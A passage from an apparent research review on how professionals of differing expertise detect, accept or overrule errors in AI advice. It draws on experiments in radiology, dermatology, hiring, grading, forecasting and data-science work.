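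The writing experiment fits this explanation closely, because the submitted texts scored the same as raw ChatGPT output. The trial with 60 law students, in which the weaker students gained mainly where GPT-4 was useful, also fits closely. The Kenyan results fit too, but they are not an independent test because the researchers developed the idea of selection to explain them.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Quality fell slightly among the best support agents, and perhaps among the top law students, although skilled people who select well should never do worse with advice they are free to ignore. They may accept a somewhat worse answer to save time, or they may not see that it is worse. In accounting, Murray reports that juniors gained less than seniors from AI that categorizes transactions. Juniors should have gained the most, because this is routine work that AI usually gets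 right. The confidence scores may have turned the routine task into one of selection, or the seniors may have worked at firms that used the software better.

In the BCG experiment, even the stronger consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on the case it got wrong, although their performance fell less than that of the weaker ones. Skilled users can benefit only if some of the AI's advice is useful, as it was for the cybercafe owner. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 paper, reported that top materials scientists are better at judging AI suggestions, but it cannot be used as evidence because MIT disavowed it in 2025.

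These studies are only loosely comparable because they also differ in the people, the measure of skill and the outcome. A grader can reward fluent prose within minutes, whereas a bad price cut affects profits over weeks. A cleaner test would randomly give the same professionals either one finished draft or a list of options of known quality, and record what they accepted. It would also need a current model, because many experts who would have produced worse work by submitting GPT-3.5's text might do better by submitting a current model's.

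### Managers who had to find the errors

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, measured error detection directly. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Each manager received five documents with built-in errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The final sample had 813 people, all with at least two years of professional experience. According to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the trial took place in January 2026.

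The researchers gave all the managers the same drafts but told some that the drafts came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee named Alex. Managers' scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, so there is no sign that they generally checked supposed AI work more or less carefully than a colleague's.

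The AI-tool group averaged 0.48 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines the catch rate, here the share of individual errors caught, with precision, the share of a reviewer's flags that point to real errors. It is twice their product divided by their sum. A manager would score 0.48 by catching 33% of the errors with 90% of flags correct, or by catching 90% of the errors with 33% of flags correct. The average therefore shows that the reviews were far from perfect, but not whether the managers were too trusting or too suspicious. The managers had about four minutes per document, so some of the shortfall must also reflect a lack of time.

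Managers at organizations that list AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey, did react to the label. Their F1 was 0.44 when the draft was attributed to an AI tool and about 7 points lower when it was attributed to an AI employee, a drop of 16%. Both the catch rate and precision fell, so greater reluctance to flag errors does not fully explain the drop. These managers also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and asked for another review more often, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. The comparison uses a minority of the sample, but the researchers found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or their own use of AI.

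All the participants had professional experience with the kind of document they reviewed, so there was no novice group. The managers had checked a short document for errors when they signed up, about a week before the main task. Their scores on this check could have shown whether the label affected better reviewers less, but the main analysis uses them only as a statistical control.

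## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

The managers who reviewed budgets and job descriptions received only documents containing errors. In most planted-error experiments, researchers mix wrong advice with right advice and score each participant on both, so they can measure false alarms as well as caught errors, which was not possible in the BCG experiment. If the researchers also choose at random which cases come with wrong advice, the harder cases do not all end up with the same kind of advice. The best-known such experiments comparing novices with experts come from medicine, where levels of training are clear and researchers can usually establish the right diagnosis.

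### What researchers gain and lose by planting errors

Waiting for an AI to make its own mistakes yields little data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected 736 decisions from 46 dermatology physicians who had help from a language model. The physician started out right and the model was wrong in only 48 of those decisions, and these are the cases that test whether a person can resist bad advice. Researchers can create as many of these cases as they need by planting errors.

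Planting errors makes these experiments less realistic. In two of the experiments below, 25% and 30% of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so catch rates may be lower in ordinary work than in these experiments. Participants may also suspect a trick, and no patient depends on their answers. Researchers can reduce suspicion by giving only correct advice at first, but this makes the AI seem more reliable than it will be, which probably lowers catch rates. Invented errors may also differ from an AI's own mistakes, which often resemble right answers. A wrong diagnosis drawn at random may be easy to reject.

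Most of these distortions affect novices and experts alike, so the comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's catch rate.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

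| Group | Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Their accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, compared with a drop of 60 points for the inexperienced radiologists.

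There were only five very experienced radiologists, so the 95% confidence interval for their 45.5% is wide, from about 34% to 57%. Their lead over the other two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists could easily be. On this measure, then, the benefit of experience appears only in the most senior group. When the suggested category was too high, however, the moderately experienced were less biased than the inexperienced. The bias in ratings was 4.0 on the researchers' scale for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

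Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The 12 images with wrong suggestions might have been difficult for everyone, so the advice may not explain all of the fall. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate in the experiment far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it would in routine screening.

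### Specialists, non-specialists and earlier image software

Two experiments predate the use of language models for medical advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice, which the researchers assigned at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from an AI.

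Among the radiologists, 28% diagnosed both cases with inaccurate advice correctly and 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The rest must have got one right, so when the advice was wrong, radiologists were right about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38%. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 points lower with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. Unlike the veterans in the mammogram experiment, then, these specialists lost as much accuracy as the less expert group when the advice was wrong. They still did better because they were better at reading X-rays to begin with.

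*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, diagnosed images of skin lesions. Participants first recorded a diagnosis alone, then saw an image classifier's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses and could change their answer. With the classifier's real output, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a separate test with 155 participants, the researchers altered the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The median participant gained 9.5 points from the real output and lost 6.3 from the altered one, and the loss appeared at every level of experience, including more than 10 years of practice.

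The 6-point loss is not directly comparable with the mammogram results, because it measures the change from each person's own unaided answer, while Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice. The equivalent gap for skin lesions is about 16 points, still much smaller than theirs. Wrong advice may have misled participants less because they recorded their own answer first, or because a random diagnosis was implausible.

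*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison with unaided readings that the mammogram experiment lacked. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The errors were the software's own; the researchers picked 10 scans on which it had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

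Without AI, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of these 30 spots as certainly free of an aneurysm. With AI, they did so for only 7 and recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the very experienced group stayed at 19. The software also raised the inexperienced group's detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. The most experienced readers in this study seem to have resisted the errors completely, but each group had only three people.

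They might not have done as well with omissions. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI and 39% with an AI that failed to mark them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less. As with the students in Skitka's flight simulation, the lack of an alert seems to have reassured them.

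### Advice from language models

The dermatology physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues used a system built on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model well behind current ones. The system retrieved medical sources and cited them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Physicians kept their answer in 65% of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the system was wrong, and in 36% of the decisions where they had been wrong and the system was right. If keeping one's answer counts as flagging the advice, these rates give a d′ of about 0.74, compared with 0.43 in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues. The physicians were therefore somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than the participants in those datasets, but still far from reliable.

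Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that no cited source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the cause is uncertain. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. The experiment also had no novice group; 33 of the 46 physicians had at least four years of experience after residency.

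An experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closer to office work because the AI drafted text for someone else to read. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and that four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. The physicians had relevant training, but the experiment had no comparison group, so it does not show how much that training helped. In a randomized trial covered in the section on training, planted errors in a language model's advice also misled physicians who had taken a course on AI.

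### Biased advice on job applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, planted racial bias instead of individual mistakes. They had 528 online participants in the United States choose three of five applicants to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Four applicants were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth applicant was unqualified. Participants made one choice without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the rates of moderate bias from tests of real language models. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both qualified applicants of one race and neither of the other.

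For high-status jobs, participants favored White applicants 49% of the time, both without AI and with neutral AI recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI severely favored White applicants and fell to 9% when it severely favored non-White applicants. Participants went along with the severe bias about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. With moderate bias, they favored each group at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's.

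Participants who first took an implicit association test selected applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. The evidence for this effect is weak, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. It also does not show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI, because some of the biased recommendations went against stereotypes, and a person who chose less stereotypically would have followed those more often.

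Distrust did not reliably protect people either. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when a severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, but their choices shifted by 49 points on average when the bias contradicted the stereotype. Hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices. This is weak evidence about professional recruiters, because the researchers recruited from the general public and the most common answer was "a small amount" of experience.

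Domain expertise was also of little use in this task. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so no single recommendation was a mistake, and a participant lost nothing by accepting it. The bias would have been obvious only to someone who compared many decisions. Employers probably can't rely on individual reviewers to notice this kind of error, however well those reviewers know the job.

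### Why experience helps

Experienced people might resist wrong advice because they reach their own answer before they consider it, because they know what is plausible, or simply because they trust the AI less. A simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Suppose a reader copies the advice in a share *f* of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise judges alone with accuracy *a*. The reader's accuracy is then:

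with right advice: *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

with wrong advice: (1 − *f*) × *a*

The difference between the two is *f*, and dividing the second by 1 − *f* gives *a*.

| Group | Share of advice copied (*f*) | Accuracy when judging alone (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 60% | 49% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 57% | 57% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 37% | 72% |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | 38% | about 60% |
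| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 40% | 84% |

On this reading, the very experienced mammogram readers copied the AI's advice less and knew more, while the radiologists who read chest X-rays knew more but did not copy less. This would explain both groups' results without assuming that they could sense which advice was wrong.

Other explanations fit the mammogram results equally well. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without advice, they must have copied 56% of the right suggestions and only 24% of the wrong ones, which would show a real ability to tell them apart. Two accuracy figures are not enough to work out three unknowns (skill and the two rates of copying), so researchers also need to measure how accurate people are without advice.

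In Kim and colleagues' study, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists dismissed the same number of false aneurysms without AI, but only the inexperienced ones changed their minds when the software marked these spots. They may have judged the spots correctly but lacked confidence in that judgment. They may also have overlooked the spots without AI, and not known what to make of them once the software pointed them out. All the radiologists had to look at the software's marks before the original scans, so the very experienced ones did not need to record their own answers first to resist the false marks.

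Recording an answer first is not enough, as the results for skin lesions and dermatology questions show. It seems to help when people are sure of their answer. In the skin-lesion experiment, experts who disagreed with the classifier switched to its diagnosis 30% of the time when they were confident and 54% when they were not, with confidence inferred from how fast they had answered. The least experienced participants tended to switch even when confident. A first answer also does not help users notice an error if the AI makes the same mistake they did. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) had novices solve problems with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, and 71% did not notice its tendency to agree.

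*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians on an invented disease, so that their medical knowledge could not help them. The 105 physicians, who had 13 years of experience on average, treated 60 fictitious patients. A supposed AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome, yet they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards judged it more effective in the first group. Members of the public had shown the same pattern in an earlier study. Professional habits alone thus did not protect physicians from the false labels when they had no medical knowledge to draw on, although the researchers did not test physicians and the public side by side.

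Evidence is mixed on whether lower trust in AI protects experts from its errors. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often as advice they thought came from a colleague. Their ratings of accurate and inaccurate advice differed by 1.0 points, compared with 0.4 for the other physicians, which suggests that knowledge protects them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, and those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. This measure of reliance combines good and bad advice, so the result could reflect either greater knowledge or less trust.

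To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to test novices and experts on the same cases without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice, and randomly assign some participants to answer before seeing the advice. None of these experiments did all of this. They also rarely recorded what happened after participants read the advice and before they decided. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 experiments on how people respond to AI advice and output. All 18 examined whether people relied on it, but only six examined whether they checked it and only two examined whether they doubted it.

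The answer matters for office work because forming an initial judgment without help takes longer there. Participants took about six seconds to diagnose a skin lesion unaided, whereas a lawyer would have to read the contracts before opening the AI's draft.

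## When experts reject correct AI advice

An expert who often overrules an AI will discard some of its correct answers along with its mistakes. This underreliance attracts little attention. If a lawyer replaces a correct paragraph in an AI draft with a worse one, the memo is worse, but nobody may ever compare the two versions. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters overruled even an AI that was always right.

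### Forecasters in national security

Research on this problem predates language models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) wrote that both experts and laypeople often choose a worse human forecast over a better algorithmic one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, but a group of professionals did not.

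The researchers recruited 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online workers. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. Participants then saw the same numerical advice, which some thought came from an algorithm and others from people, and could revise their answers.

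Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved their forecast toward the advice. Someone who goes from 40% to 30% after seeing advice of 20% has given it a weight of 50%. Laypeople moved further when they were told the advice came from an algorithm rather than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either kind, less than the roughly 30% that is usual in such research. The laypeople were more accurate than the professionals when the advice was said to come from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was said to come from people.

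That loss of accuracy was measured on only three events, too few to show how much accuracy experts would lose over a career by ignoring such advice. The researchers scored forecasts by their squared error, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on the sanctions. It had rated the sanctions 12% likely, and they came two days before the end of the year. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. If the sanctions had come a week later, the average would have been 0.18.

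The professionals also discounted advice from people, so they seem to have been confident in their own judgment rather than suspicious of machines. The "algorithm" was an average of human estimates. Laypeople also underused this advice. In a further experiment with 671 people, those given an average of 314 people's estimates moved only 34% of the way toward it, although they would have done best to adopt it outright.

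### Radiologists with a capable AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a 2019 image classifier trained on more than 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists.

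The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates toward those predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident but got worse when it was uncertain.

In the model that best fits the data, radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treat the two as independent when they are not. Underweighting alone could not have made diagnoses worse, because moving partway toward useful information still helps.

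To see how the mistakes combine, suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises them to 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction alone would do the same. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability stays at 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent but gives it half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4) instead of 4, and arrives at 89%. That estimate is too low if the prediction is based on new evidence and too high if it is based on the same shadow.

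Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). Agarwal and colleagues still report both mistakes in the August 2026 version of their paper.

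The experiment had no novices, so it shows that experts underuse AI but not that they do so more than novices. It also used the combined opinion of five senior radiologists as the correct answer, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. If the AI detected something that the panel missed, the AI was counted as wrong.

### Teachers and a harsh grade

Experts do not always discount AI, however. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers regrade a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given this grade and others that an AI had. The teachers also had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The 5 was always wrong, because the student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The experiment therefore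 measures whether teachers correct bad advice, not whether they reject good advice.

The researchers report that the "grading fairness gap", the distance between a teacher's own grade and the fair one, was 22% larger when a harsh grade of 5 came from the AI than when it came from a colleague. The gap averaged 1.39 points in the colleague group, and the AI label added an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. Without the adjustment, the AI group's average was 1.59 points, about 14% larger. Copying the 5 would have left a gap of 3 points, so teachers in both groups removed roughly half of the error on average.

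For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. That is hard to reconcile with how teachers rated the graders. They rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

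The teachers corrected less of the harshness in the AI's grading than in a colleague's, even though they were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Years of teaching made no significant difference to this effect. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the researchers warn that differences between some of these groups are uncertain. Domain expertise had little chance to help, because anyone could work out the fair grade from the list.

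### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

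People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Whether the participants were experts, crowd workers or another group made no significant difference. This suggests that a person's professional title matters less than whether they are better than the AI at the task.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People classifying images of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI.

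These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. The estimate assumes that people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, and that people changed nothing when both were right or both were wrong. By this estimate, when only one was right, people picked the right answer about 86% of the time for birds and 60% for hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI in those cases would have been right 69% of the time for the reviews. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and a bird may offer more visible clues than a fake review.

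In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without outliers. More capable systems have therefore not removed the shortfall, although many of these experiments probably used models that are now outdated, because peer review takes time. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers did not establish that the division of labor caused the difference.

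Experts might do better if they had more chance to learn where an AI goes wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told whether they had been right. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better, by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Office workers mostly don't get this kind of feedback.

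### The rising cost of overruling

AI already outperforms experts at some knowledge work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of scholarly articles were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts. As AI improves, experts lose more by overruling it indiscriminately.

The table shows two reviewers who each overrule 10% of the AI's right answers. One catches 44% of the AI's errors, as the EduPanel experts did, and the other catches 76%. The table assumes that every error they catch becomes a right answer and every right answer they overrule becomes a wrong one.

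| AI right on its own | After review, 44% of errors caught | After review, 76% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.2% | 85.8% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 89.9% |

Overruling the AI raises accuracy only when the odds that the AI is right are lower than the reviewer's catch rate divided by their false-alarm rate. The less discerning reviewer therefore lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time, and the more discerning reviewer does so above about 88%. Neither can raise accuracy above 90%, because both reject a tenth of the AI's correct answers.

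Reviewers can remain useful for longer as AI improves by overruling it less often. If each kept the same discernment but overruled only 1% of right answers, the less discerning reviewer would catch about 12% of the errors and improve an AI that was right up to about 92% of the time. The more discerning reviewer would catch about 37% and improve an AI that was right up to about 97% of the time. Discernment therefore determines how accurate an AI can become before an expert's interventions do more harm than good.

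The table overstates the harm when a flag only leads to a second look. A partner who questions a correct paragraph, checks the contract and then restores the paragraph has lost some time, but the final answer is still correct.

### What experts know that the AI does not

Experts may also have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history improved diagnoses even though the AI's predictions did not. The AI had no access to that history because of privacy rules. When discussing grading, some of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could know that a student had been ill or had missed lessons because a teacher was absent. A firm can give an AI more of its files, but a lawyer may still know something from a phone call that nobody wrote down.

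Experts can also help because their mistakes differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combined groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed and partly canceled out. This supports asking an expert for an independent answer more than it supports letting the same expert overrule the AI after reading its answer.

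Average accuracy also gives a harmless slip the same weight as a disastrous one, but the professional who signs the work is responsible for the disaster. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the more discerning reviewer from the table checks 1,000 of its answers. The reviewer corrects about 8 errors and spoils 99 right answers. The review is still worthwhile if each error would have done more than 13 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. A missed contract that ruins an acquisition could easily do that much more harm than a needless caveat in a memo.

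This argument holds only if the expert catches the disastrous errors, not just minor ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and an expert who overrules the AI on matters of style or habit does not protect the client from a missing contract. Overruling the AI is most justified when the expert can point to a specific fact that the AI did not have.

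## How professionals check AI work

Some researchers watch people while they check AI work, because scoring only the final decision cannot show whether someone who failed to correct an error never looked for it, looked in the wrong place, or saw it and let it pass. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers compare this with screen recordings and logs. Most such studies are small because they take a long time to run and analyze, so they are better for learning how errors get through than for measuring how often they do.

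### Twenty professionals and one hiring assessment

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. All of them used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planned its own steps and carried them out by writing and running code. Newer models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days but no AI.

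Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data such as hours spent in meetings and on email. They were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for that information and explain what the results could and could not show.

Two researchers graded each participant's notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) on whether it was complete and whether its method was sound. Participants also answered questions about what they had built. Ma and colleagues counted eight participants as experts, based on self-rated data-science experience and skills.

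| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the notebook | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Built a working model | 6 | 9 |
| Built a model with the main error | 4 | 7 |
| Recognized or knowingly avoided that error | 2 | 0 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than experts', apparently because of how people worked. Participants who pasted the instructions into the agent averaged 82% for completeness and 51% for validity. The five who explored the data and broke the task into parts, four of them experts, averaged 18% for completeness and 65% for validity. All four participants who gave the agent substantive criticism were experts.

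Across the whole group, people who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task (a correlation of 0.59) but understood less of it (−0.73). Ma and colleagues add that these people were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is weaker. The participants who understood their work best scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for the others, and this gap could easily be due to chance.

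Expertise did not help people who did not review the AI's output. Three of the eight experts could not answer any of the questions about their own work. One of them had given the task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. That expert explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

### An error behind a good score

The main error was what data scientists call label leakage. Suppose the agent marks everyone with long evening hours and few meetings as having left the company, then trains a model to predict who left from the same two measures. The model only has to reproduce the agent's rule, so its accuracy is above 90%, but that score doesn't measure how well it predicts real resignations. The code runs without problems, and the high score looks like success.

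Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this error in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognized or deliberately avoided it. They had explored the data first, chosen the method themselves and criticized what the agent produced. One started with a simple model and added complexity gradually, so that a person could still interpret it. The other picked "the most straightforward signal" to keep track of what was happening. This let them see how the stand-in for resignations was made, which someone reading a finished notebook would have had to reconstruct. It was also slow. The second data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had completed only an eighth of it.

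Other participants used checks that were very unlikely to expose the error. One novice had agents critique each other, and another asked the agent whether the prototype included everything on the list of requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks without noticing the leakage. The participant who trusted AI least, a designer, kept reading even though she admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." Her distrust made the session stressful but did not help her work out where to look.

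Two of the six experts and none of the nine novices recognized the error, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The measure of expertise also mixes domain expertise with AI experience, because a quarter of its questions asked how often people used AI for data science. Experts tended to trust AI more, and only one was classed as skeptical, so the effects of knowledge and trust are hard to separate.

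After the main task, the participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. The researchers had planted eight errors, five of which were visible in the text. Participants could find the other three only by comparing a claim with the code or the results. For example, the notebook's text explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but never mentioned that the correlations were practically zero, and no participant noticed this. Within the notebook, participants caught 28% of the errors visible in the text and 5% of those that required a comparison.

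### Where the expected answer comes from

A reviewer who compares an answer with the data needs some idea of what the answer should be. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 22 people with data-analysis experience judged answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a GPT-4 tool that wrote and ran code. The participants did 52 checks, 39 of them on answers with a real mistake. They usually began with the AI's explanation and code, and often turned to the data once something looked wrong.

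In one task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products in a store's catalog, and it overlooked those sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". A data scientist noticed that the AI's list included products rated below 5, even though the original table showed more than five products with a rating of 5. The data scientist then traced the steps back and found the missing brand. In another task, a program manager noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. In both cases, the reviewer had an expectation that did not come from the AI, and neither reviewer needed specialist knowledge of cosmetics or cinema to catch the error.

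Another participant checked the AI's answer to a question about how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, saw that the result matched, and accepted it. This check repeated the AI's misreading of the question, so it could only have found mistakes in how the AI carried out its method.

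Participants' backgrounds influenced where they looked. Those accustomed to large datasets looked at the tables, while software engineers tended to treat the task as a code review. Some who did not know Python, the language the AI used, followed the AI's steps by translating them into a database language they knew. Gu and colleagues had no comparison group of complete beginners. They had also shown everyone an AI mistake in a practice task, which probably made participants more alert than usual.

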